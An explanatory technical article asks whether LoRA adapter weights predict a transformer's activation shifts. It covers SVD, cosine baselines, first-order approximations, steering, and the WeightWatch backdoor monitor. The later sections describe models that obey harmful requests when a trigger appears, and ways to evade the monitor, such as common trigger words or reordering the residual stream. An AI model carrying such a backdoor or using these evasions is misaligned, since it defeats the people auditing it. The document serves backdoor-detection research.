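# Can an adapter's weights predict what it does to a transformer's activations?

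## What an adapter changes, and where its effect appears

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that multiply vectors by large matrices of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights after the main training, using a smaller body of text, to give the model a skill, a style or knowledge of a subject. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often train an adapter instead. An adapter consists of a pair of thin matrices for each weight matrix they want to change, and they add the product of each pair to the original matrix.

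The adapter file contains only these matrices. Its effect appears in the vectors that the model computes for each input (its activations) and eventually in the text that the model produces. Anyone can compute the matrices' directions, their size, how that size is spread over the directions, and their similarity to the matrices of other adapters. Any of these properties might predict how the activations move, how that movement passes through the remaining layers, and how the model then behaves. They might also predict little, since the activations also depend on the input text and on billions of weights that the adapter does not change.

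Predicting an adapter's effects from its weights would be useful because weights can be inspected without running the model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the Hugging Face download site in July 2025, and developers often don't release their training data. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, add that testing each adapter with prompts is slow and sensitive to the prompts' wording. Prompts can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger string appears, and an auditor who doesn't know the string will probably never type it. Prompting can work poorly even without a trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), AI agents tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Agents with information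 from the models' activations did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well on the details. This result supports looking inside a model, but leaves open whether the weights would have worked as well as the activations.

### The residual stream and the matrices around it

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). In the paper's terms, a block reads from the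 stream by multiplying it by the block's own matrices, and writes to the stream by adding its result. Because the stream is a sum, rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the model's output. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, so researchers compare lengths and angles, which the rotation preserves.

Attention moves information between positions through several parallel heads. In each head, the query and key matrices turn each token's residual-stream vector into a query and a key, which are shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key determines how heavily the head weights the earlier token. The value matrix produces a value vector for each token. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and the output matrix turns the average into a residual-stream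 vector.

The MLP works on each position separately. In the design common since the Llama models, a gate matrix and an up matrix each expand the stream into a longer vector of hidden units. The model passes the gate matrix's output through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the up matrix's output. The down matrix maps the product back to the width of the stream.

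| Matrix | Reads from | Writes into |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | residual stream | the head's query–key space |
| Value | residual stream | the head's value space |
| Output | the head's value space | residual stream |
| Gate, up | residual stream | MLP hidden units |
| Down | MLP hidden units | residual stream |

(Before each block reads, the model also rescales the stream to a standard size, which the table ignores.)

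Only the output and down matrices write directly to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan restrict their analysis to these two because they "directly influence activations". A change to a query matrix affects the stream indirectly, by changing a head's queries, then the attention weights, and then what the output matrix writes. In some models the combined width of all the query vectors equals the width of the stream, so code can compute a cosine between a direction in query space and a residual-stream vector without raising an error. That cosine is meaningless because the two vectors belong to different spaces.

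The inner spaces have no fixed scale. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying a head's query matrix by any nonzero number c and its key matrix by 1/c leaves every prediction of the model unchanged. The value and output matrices can be rescaled in a similar way, as can the up and down matrices. Multiplying a value-space direction by the head's output matrix converts it to a residual-stream vector, which the attention weights then scale. No fixed matrix does this for queries, keys or gates, because they affect the residual stream through a nonlinear function. An up matrix's contribution depends on the gate's value for each input.

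### What LoRA adds

The standard adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA freezes W and adds an update

ΔW = sBA,

where A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scale, usually a chosen constant α divided by r. The rank r is small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose stream is 12,288 numbers wide. With rank 4, and with only the query and value matrices adapted, the file to be stored shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. They initialise A at random and B at zero, so that training starts from the unmodified model. Their own experiments adapted attention matrices only; many later adapters cover the MLP as well.

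The update first takes the dot product of the input x with each of A's r rows. It then uses the resulting r numbers as weights in a sum of B's r columns. The update therefore responds only to the part of x that lies in the span of A's rows (its read directions), and its output always lies in the span of B's columns (its write directions).

For example, let s = 1, let B have the columns (4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and let A have the rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Then ΔW has the rows (0, 4, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and it maps the input (1, 1, 5) to (4, 3, 0). The third input coordinate never affects what the update adds, and the update never changes the third output coordinate.

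### Singular values, size and stable rank

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with one read direction v, one write direction u and one gain σ, the singular value:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. In the example, the largest singular value is 4, because the update multiplies the second input coordinate by 4 and puts the result in the first output coordinate. The other singular value is 3, and it belongs to the part of the update that maps the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. An input of length one produces an output of length at most 4.

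An update's total size is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. Here it is √(16 + 9) = 5. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, measures how many directions account for the update's size. In this example it is 25/16, or about 1.56. If the singular values were 4 and 0.4, the ordinary rank would still be two, but the stable rank would be 1.01 because one direction would account for almost all of the size. These quantities, like the SVD itself, are computed from ΔW without any input, so they cannot show whether the model ever produces vectors along a given read direction.

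### Why comparisons must use the product

The same update has infinitely many factorisations. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, since G and G⁻¹ cancel. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) made this symmetry the basis of neural networks that take adapters as input, and Han and colleagues treat it as the main obstacle to reading adapter weights.

In the example, let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The columns of B become (4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0), and the rows of A become (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). ΔW is unchanged, but the new second column of B has a cosine of only 0.6 with the old one. Flipping the sign of both factors also leaves ΔW unchanged, but the old and new B then have a cosine of −1, as if the adapters were opposites. The rows of A and the columns of B still span the same subspaces, so the read and write directions are well defined as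 subspaces, but individual rows and columns have no meaning on their own. Kim proves that deleting one of the r numbered components of an adapter can change ΔW by as little as the smallest singular value of ΔW or by an arbitrarily large amount, depending only on which factorisation the file holds. In the example, deleting the second component changes ΔW by 3 with the original factors and by 5 with the new ones.

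Comparisons should therefore use the product BA. Han and colleagues compute its exact SVD from the factors, without building the full matrix. They split B into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a small r × r remainder (a QR decomposition), and do the same with Aᵀ. They then take the SVD of the product of the two remainders and multiply the resulting directions by the matrices with perpendicular unit columns to get the directions for BA. The sign of each pair of directions remains arbitrary, as does the choice of directions that share a singular value.

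To compare two updates, one can flatten each into a long vector and take the dot product. From the factors this is

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = s₁s₂ tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both brackets are only r × r if the adapters share a rank. Comparing an update with itself gives its squared Frobenius norm, and in the example both factorisations return 25, as they should. Dividing the inner product by the two norms gives the weight cosine. For a whole adapter one sums the inner products and the squared norms over all adapted matrices before dividing. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, a page of an independent project's wiki, describes this calculation for 134 adapters of the model Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on one personality trait, with rank 64 and 248 adapted matrices. A dense update to a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix has 6.6 million entries, while each bracket has 4,096.

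### Activation shifts and steering vectors

The activation shift is the adapted model's residual-stream vector minus the base model's, for the same input, layer and token position. It is easily confused with the adapter's own output. Adapting one matrix changes its output for a fixed input x by exactly ΔWx, but the shift at a given layer also includes what the adapter added in every earlier layer and the changes in the frozen weights' outputs caused by the altered stream. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) sets the shift equal to BAx, although its adapters changed the query, key, value and output matrices of Gemma-2-9B, and only the output matrix writes into the residual stream. For the rank-4 adapter, the mean length of the measured shift grew from about 18 after layer 5 to about 321 after layer 38. These figures describe the whole accumulated change, so they cannot be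 read as the output of any one BA.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) writes this as a ↦ a + λs, where a is the stream after a chosen layer, s is the steering vector and λ is its strength (this s is not LoRA's scale). The term originally had a narrower meaning. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), whose author claims to have coined the term, defines it as a vector that makes a model reproduce one particular text exactly. The term now usually means a vector that represents a property. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains one by subtracting the activations for a prompt such as "hate" from those for "love"; later methods average such differences over many examples.

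A shift can itself serve as a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning* averages the shifts at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. When it adds the scaled averages to the fine-tuned model's stream, the model generates text that resembles the fine-tuning data. But a LoRA update changes a layer differently from a steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a changed layer's weights as W + ΔW and its bias as b + Δb, where the bias is a constant that the layer adds whatever its input. Adding a steering vector directly after a down matrix is equivalent to changing b. LoRA in its usual form leaves b unchanged and adds ΔWx, which varies with the input x. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that even a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

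### How large a cosine has to be

Much of the evidence on adapters consists of cosines, which are hard to interpret without knowing what values chance would produce. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions averages zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d, a standard result included in Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer's *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the deviations of the angle from 90° approach a normal distribution as d grows. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a typical deviation of 0.051 for 384 dimensions, or about 2.9° around the right angle. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, the typical deviation is 0.020.

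Flattened weight updates have far more dimensions than residual-stream vectors, so the cosine between two independent random updates to a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix has a spread of only about 1/2,560, or 0.0004. The wiki on the 134 adapters gives a cosine of about 0.017 between adapters trained for the same trait from different random starting points. That is about thirteen times the wiki's measured floor of 0.0013 for different traits, though it would be unremarkable between two of the model's residual-stream vectors. The measured floor is a better baseline than the formula because adapters that share a base model and a training format are not random draws. Activations call for the same caution, since Elhage and colleagues found token embeddings concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, and such vectors will have larger cosines by chance than 1/√d suggests.

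Picking the best of many comparisons again raises the similarity expected by chance. Prasanth K matched each of 16,384 directions extracted from the activation shifts to the closest of 16,384 directions extracted from the base model, and found a mean best cosine of about 0.071. In the same 3,584 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions would reach about 0.067. The study instead compares its mean with zero, the expected cosine for a single random pair, and concludes that there is a weak but real alignment. Its median best matches, between 0.065 and 0.068, are what chance alone would produce. The slightly higher mean probably comes from the fewer than 1% of directions whose best match exceeded 0.3.

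## From a weight change to an activation shift: what the mathematics guarantees

Suppose an adapter adds an update ΔW to a single weight matrix whose input is the vector z. The matrix's output then changes by exactly ΔWz, however large the update is. No rule this simple holds exactly at later layers, so researchers use a first-order approximation there, which assumes the update is small.

### The first-order formula

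Multiply the whole adapter by a strength t, so that t = 0 gives the base model and t = 1 the adapted model. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, differentiate the residual stream at a chosen layer with respect to strengths of this kind. The chain rule shows what the derivative contains. At a small strength, the edited matrix's output changes by tΔWz, and the layers above turn this into a change of J(x)tΔWz at the chosen layer. J(x) is a Jacobian: the matrix of partial derivatives of the chosen layer's vector with respect to the edited matrix's output, computed in the base model for the input text x. If the adapter edits several matrices, their contributions add up, and setting t to 1 gives

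activation shift ≈ sum over m of Jₘ(x) ΔWₘ zₘ(x),

where m runs over the edited matrices. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the full sum also has terms for earlier positions. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes the same approximation for one matrix as f(W; x) + J vec(ΔW), where vec(ΔW) is the flattened update and this larger J already contains z.

A toy model with two weights, both equal to 1, shows what the approximation omits. The model multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If both weights rise by 0.1, the output becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, a shift of 0.21. The formula gives 0.1 for each weight, or 0.2 in total, and omits the 0.01 that comes from the product of the two changes. If both weights rise by 1, the true shift is 3 and the formula gives 2. Kunda and colleagues bound this error by the size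 of the second derivatives times the square of the strength. Halving a small strength therefore roughly halves the shift but cuts the error to about a quarter.

### What the adapter file does not contain

The adapter file contains only ΔW. Computing z and J requires running the model on text, even when all the frozen weights are known. J depends on the text because the slopes of the nonlinear functions and the attention weights change with the input.

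The weights carry some information about z. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training example changes the matrix by a multiple of gzᵀ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and every row of gzᵀ is a multiple of z. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) therefore treats each row of an update as a weighted sum of training inputs, and uses the rows to reconstruct those inputs approximately. The argument is weaker for LoRA, because A's rows start at random values and training only adds combinations of inputs to them. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) measured how far the rows move towards the inputs in a 7B model. In most groups of matrices, the trained read directions captured more of the inputs' squared length than the random starting directions had, though in one down matrix they captured less. The read directions are therefore partly informative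 about the training text, but users may later send quite different text.

### The mean input and the shared component

Let μ be the average of z over some body of text. Then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The adapter's output at this matrix is the sum of a shared component, ΔWμ, which is the same for every input, and an input-specific component, ΔW(z − μ), which averages to zero. The average squared length of the output is the squared length of ΔWμ plus the average squared length of ΔW(z − μ). An adapter can therefore act much like a change of bias wherever the inputs have a large mean.

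Some models have such inputs. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, apply the same split to the inputs of linear layers, because a large mean causes rounding problems when a model trains with 4-bit numbers. Late in the training of Qwen3-0.6B, one direction dominated the activations at the input to the MLP in layer 27, and the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with it. The mean also grew during training relative to the typical length of the inputs. A large mean makes a large shared component possible but doesn't guarantee one, because an update whose read directions are perpendicular to μ has no shared component.

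At a later layer, the average shift is, to first order, the average of J(x)ΔWz. This would equal JΔWμ if J were the same for all inputs. In practice J varies, so the input-specific component may not average to zero. Suppose an adapter adds +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later gate passes only positive values. The adapter's average output is zero, but the average shift after the gate is 0.5.

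### Comparing two adapters

The similarity of two adapters' outputs at the same matrix depends on the inputs as well. For one input, the inner product of the outputs is (ΔW₁z)·(ΔW₂z), which equals tr(ΔW₁zzᵀΔW₂ᵀ). Averaging over inputs affects only zzᵀ, and gives

average inner product of outputs = tr(ΔW₁ΣΔW₂ᵀ),

where Σ, the second-moment matrix, is the average of zzᵀ. If Σ is a constant c times the identity, the right-hand side is c times the ordinary inner product of the weights, and the weight cosine measures output similarity correctly. No other Σ makes this true for every pair of updates. To see why, take two updates with the same unit write direction and with read directions a and b. The outputs have an average inner product of aᵀΣb and the weights have an inner product of aᵀb. These are proportional for all choices of a and b only if Σ is a multiple of the identity.

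For LoRA factors the formula becomes s₁s₂ tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂ΣA₁ᵀ)), which is the weight inner product with Σ inserted between the read directions. If every write direction of one adapter is perpendicular to every write direction of the other, B₁ᵀB₂ is zero and the adapters' outputs are perpendicular on every input. Perpendicular read directions don't guarantee this, because A₂ΣA₁ᵀ can be large even when A₂A₁ᵀ is zero.

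Σ equals μμᵀ plus the covariance of the inputs, so a dominant mean like the one in Qwen3-0.6B puts Σ far from the identity. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance of middle-layer activations in models with very large activation values, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models whose activations grow gradually with depth, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds. The weight cosine should therefore be a worse guide in some models than in others.

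Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, arrives at the same weighting from a different problem, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. With a linear output layer on top of frozen features, an update Δ raises the old task's loss by exactly ½ΔᵀΣΔ. The update does not change that loss if it lies entirely in directions that the old task's inputs never use. Störk tested the idea in a small experiment that meets the theory's assumptions exactly, merging solutions for five rotated versions of a digit-recognition task. Merging with the Σ-weighted inner product left an error of 0.032, compared with 0.38 for ordinary averaging in weight space, and reached an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.903 for separate solutions.

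At later layers, the Jacobian J reweights the write directions too. If J did not vary between inputs, the average inner product of the two shifts would be tr(JΔW₁ΣΔW₂ᵀJᵀ), so even perpendicular write directions could lead to similar shifts. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) flattens all of an adapter's updates into one vector τ and gives their average squared effect on the output as τᵀAτ. The matrix A is an average over inputs of products of Jacobians, with one row and one column for every weight. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) notes that two LoRA components of equal norm can therefore change a task's loss by different amounts.

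### Two small examples

Suppose two adapters have the same unit write direction u and the read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each adapter's output is u times the dot product of its read direction with the input z. The weight cosine is 0, but if the mean input is (5, 5), both mean outputs are 5u. If the input coordinates also vary independently with variance 1, Σ has the rows (26, 25) and (25, 26), and the Σ-weighted cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. The adapters produce similar outputs on most inputs because the difference between an input's two coordinates is usually small compared with their mean of 5.

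If the read directions are instead (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the mean input is (1, −2), the weight cosine is 0.8. The second read direction gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4, so the mean outputs are u and −0.4u, and the shared components point in opposite directions.

Opposite shared components do not make the outputs opposite on every input. With the same fluctuations of variance 1, the shared components contribute −0.4 to the average inner product and the input-specific components contribute +0.8, for a total of 0.4 and a Σ-weighted cosine of about 0.26. With a variance below 0.5, the total would be negative. Comparing average shifts can therefore give a different result from comparing shifts input by input for the same two adapters, and the weight cosine need not agree with either.

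### Steering and fine-tuning in a gated MLP

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (ICML, 2026), Adila, Cooper and colleagues use a first-order comparison to study where an edit to the activations could replace fine-tuning. They call all such edits steering, including those that depend on the input, so their term covers more than fixed steering vectors.

They start with the gated MLP. Write W_g, W_u and W_d for its gate, up and down matrices, h for its input, φ for the nonlinear function and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The hidden vector is m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), and the output is W_d m. Adding a small Δh to the input changes the output by approximately

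W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)].

Changing the three matrices instead changes the output by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)].

This second expression is the first-order formula applied to one MLP. For the down matrix, z is m and J is the identity. For the gate and up matrices, z is h, and J is W_d with its columns rescaled by amounts that depend on h.

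The brackets have the same form, but only fine-tuning has the extra term (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for some updates that steering before it cannot, because an edit to the output can supply (ΔW_d)m directly. However, their term-by-term comparison does not prove that steering before the MLP cannot produce these updates. If the MLP's Jacobian is invertible, then for a single input some Δh reproduces the whole first-order change, including (ΔW_d)m. That Δh would differ between inputs and might be too large for the approximation to hold. Matching the bracketed terms also requires one Δh to reproduce the effects of both ΔW_g and ΔW_u.

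Steering directly after the MLP still misses what fine-tuning changes in attention. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole block, once the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. Their ideal edit there is the activation shift itself. They report that the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer, in one Llama model on one dataset of sentence-completion questions (Winogrande). This does not support their conclusion that steering after the MLP covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, because they measured the lengths of whole outputs rather than of the changes that fine-tuning makes. The structural argument holds without the figure, because an edit after the block can depend on everything in the stream, including attention's output.

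Moving the edit there can introduce an error, which they quantify for linear edits. An edit after the block acts on a sum that includes the MLP's output, so it can reproduce an edit made directly after the MLP only if the sum preserves the relevant differences between inputs. The error is small when the MLP keeps similar data points close together and dissimilar ones apart.

### Why the two kinds of edit are not interchangeable

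Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions. They hold the MLP's hidden features F(x) fixed and write the base block as x + W₂F(x), where W₂ is the down matrix. Fine-tuning W₂ changes how the features enter the output but leaves x as it is. A linear edit after the block multiplies x and W₂F(x) by the same matrix, so it cannot adjust one without the other. Together, the two edits can produce almost any combination Cx + DF(x): the steering edit turns the sum into C times itself, and the down matrix becomes C⁻¹D. (The published proof has the inverse of C − I at this step, which is a slip, but the result stands whenever C is invertible.)

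In a one-dimensional example, let F(x) be x for positive x and zero otherwise, and let the base block compute x + F(x). Fine-tuning can produce x + αF(x) for any α, and steering can produce β(x + F(x)) for any β. Neither edit alone can produce the absolute value of x, which is −x + 2F(x), but the two together can. The proof covers only changes to the down matrix. Fine-tuning the gate and up matrices would change F and could produce additional functions.

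Adila and colleagues found that training a LoRA adapter and a steering edit together barely improved on training either one alone. Early in training, both learn from the same errors in the model's output, so they tend to acquire the same write directions. The researchers confirmed this overlap at three layers of a Llama model. They then forced the steering edit to write only in directions perpendicular to the columns of LoRA's B. On 100 Winogrande prompts, the shifts from the two edits went from strongly correlated to nearly perpendicular.

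### What the accuracy results support

The main method adds a trained rank-8 edit, h ↦ h + W₂φ(W₁h), after every block, where W₁ and W₂ are here two thin matrices and φ can be the identity. Adila and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks (reading comprehension, commonsense, mathematics and nested lists) and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The conference's abstract for *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a wider range for the gap, 0.4% to 1.5%. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the edit 0.9 points below, which contradicts the claim that the method consistently beats LoRA.

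A variant that trains only one fixed vector per layer did worse, losing 1.7 to 4.7 points on average. In instruction tuning, the rank-16 edit won 11.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, LoRA won 10.5% and full fine-tuning won 11.5%, with standard errors of about half a point. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, a small reasoning model scored about 84% with the steering edits and 81.5% with LoRA. Joint training with the perpendicularity constraint had or tied for the best score in five of nine model-benchmark combinations. Where it won outright, it beat the next-best method by at most 0.6 points.

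These results show that edits to activations can substitute for fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence on whether a weight update predicts an activation shift, because Adila and colleagues trained the edits on the tasks and did not compute them from any ΔW. Two models can also be equally accurate with quite different activations. The researchers take the success of linear edits as support for their first-order analysis, but a linear edit can be large, so its success does not show that the weight updates are small enough for the approximation. They acknowledge that the analysis may not hold for large changes, and that steering at every layer makes it hard to separate the benefit of where the edits are made from the benefit of making more of them.

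### Where the first-order account should fail

Whether trained adapters are small enough for the first-order formula has to be tested. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* cites experimental support for the approximation in pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, penalising distance from the pretrained weights to keep training in the linear range. A user can check a given adapter by running it at half strength. If the shift at the layer of interest is not close to half the full shift, the first-order formula omits important effects.

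One likely cause is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, so a large addition shrinks everything else. For example, rescaling the vector (10, 0) to length one gives (1, 0). Adding (0, 1) before rescaling gives about (0.995, 0.0995), close to the first-order estimate of (1, 0.1). Adding (0, 10) gives about (0.71, 0.71), but the estimate is (1, 1), which rescaling can never produce because its length isn't one. Adila and colleagues' bound on the error after normalisation divides the original error by the spread of the vector's entries, so the same error matters more in a small stream than in a large one.

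First-order estimates can also fail in attention, because attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens and an adapter raises one token's score by 4, that token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98, whereas a first-order estimate would give 1.5. If an adapter changes both queries and keys, the scores also include a product of the two changes, which the first-order estimate omits.

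Updates in different layers interact in the same way as the two weights of the toy model, and over many layers the effect can be large. If each of 32 layers multiplied a signal by 1.01 instead of 1, the signal would grow by 37%, and the first-order estimate would be 32%. With a factor of 1.05, the signal would grow by 376%, and the estimate would be 160%. This case is extreme because real updates seldom all act along one direction, but it shows that individually small updates can have a large combined effect.

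Störk's experiments found a similar failure in deep networks whose features change during training. The correlation between the prediction from a fixed Σ and the actual forgetting fell to about 0.4. A formula based on the change in the network's outputs remained exact, but using it requires running the changed network.

Kunda and colleagues show that the approximation can still be useful. They trained adapters for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three models, and averaged each adapter's first-order shift over chat prompts to get a single steering vector. The vectors, added at one layer, produced the desired styles 42.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best of five existing steering methods. The advantage was large on Qwen2.5-VL-3B (55.4% against 25.4%) and negligible on Gemma-4-E2B (31.8% against 31.3%). The adapters' own weight updates,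 added together and applied at all layers, produced the desired styles 78.2% of the time. Higher-order effects may explain part of that gap, but the steering vectors also acted at only one layer and could not adapt to the prompt.

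## The view that the weights can be read without running the model

The first-order formula multiplies ΔW by the inputs z and the Jacobian J, neither of which is in an adapter file. Some researchers still start from the weights, with good reason. For anyone who has the base model, ΔW is a complete record of what fine-tuning changed, and it causes every difference between the two models' activations on any text. Recorded activations cover only the prompts that somebody tried, so they can miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered, even though the weights that implement it are in the file.

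Methods that learn from activations also need examples of what they are meant to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark for detecting a concept in text. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the score (1 is perfect) dropped from 0.70 to 0.24 for sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned features, and from 0.70 to 0.04 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Triggered prompts probably make up much less than 1% of real traffic.

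The record in the weights is also short enough to inspect. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 read directions and 16 write directions per matrix. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but the SVD sorts the directions of its weight change by size. Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect the largest ones to be informative. Each gradient step on an input z has the form gzᵀ, so training that keeps fitting a single input produces an update of rank one. Training a model to give one kind of response to one trigger string is close to this case.

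### From singular vectors to a monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan turned the idea into a program, WeightWatch. Its first steps use no text. It subtracts the base model's attention-output and MLP-down matrices from the fine-tuned model's and takes the SVD of each difference. For each, it keeps the write directions with the 20 largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer.

The program then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, it computes the cosine between every token's residual-stream vector and each of that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values. It keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens and ignores the last three layers. If a later conversation contains a token whose cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, the program flags the conversation.

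False alarms become rarer as the program processes more conversations. Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction. The next ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with separate user and assistant ranges, t is 2,320, and 45,000 conversations give a bound of about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because a conversation that is unusual along one direction tends to be unusual along others.

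WeightWatch therefore uses the weights to choose which directions to watch, but it needs activations to establish what is normal and detect exceptions. The cosine is computed on the whole stream, including whatever the base model would have written along the same direction, so a flag does not prove that the update caused the alignment. The method does not use the read directions, which are the starting point of *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a study of image generators.

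### What the monitor detected

The main tests used versions of Llama-2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some acquired the backdoor through LoRA, some through full fine-tuning, and some through reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. The program learned its ranges from two collections of conversations, WildChat and UltraChat.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chat |
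|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | a phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | a topic (OpenAI) | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
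| Reinforcement learning | one string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The full fine-tuning figures are averages over 15 checkpoints, and the reinforcement learning figures are averages over five models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the false-alarm rate was between 0.07% and 0.39%.

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as detection of 93% to 100%, but those figures leave out the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. They attribute that failure to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the recorded ranges already included the model's response to them. Common trigger words explain only part of the failure, because when they retrained the model with three rare trigger strings, detection from the prompt rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%.

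The detection rate also depended on the quality of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained the fully fine-tuned models on a small, inconsistent dataset that made them incoherent, and the program flagged 38% to 82% of triggered prompts, depending on the type of trigger. When they used cleaner data, the program reached the rates in the table. A real attacker could use either kind of data.

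On the five reinforcement-learning models, they also tried a detector that uses the length of the activation shift at the middle layer but not its direction. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on ordinary chat, it caught more than 96% of triggered prompts on two models but only 12% to 52% on the other three. The same training had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, so harmful prompts without a trigger also produced long shifts. Directions taken from the weights separated the two effects. This is good evidence that the weights provide information that a crude measurement of activations misses, but it doesn't show whether they would do better than a detector that used the shift's direction.

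The method depends heavily on having the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the SVD of the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the originals, the program still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models. On the other three it caught between 6% and 41%, at a false-alarm rate of about 10%, which was no better than chance on two of them. An attacker could also reorder the coordinates of the residual stream throughout the fine-tuned model, which would leave its behaviour unchanged but make the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the enormous difference in weights would at least reveal the manipulation.

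### What the directions mean

According to Zhong and Raghunathan, the top singular vectors "correspond to newly acquired behaviors". In one of the reinforcement-learning models, a single direction in layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. PCA on the activations achieved a similar separation with 313 triggered prompts but failed with ten. The layer 4 direction ranked twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at only the top few would have missed it.

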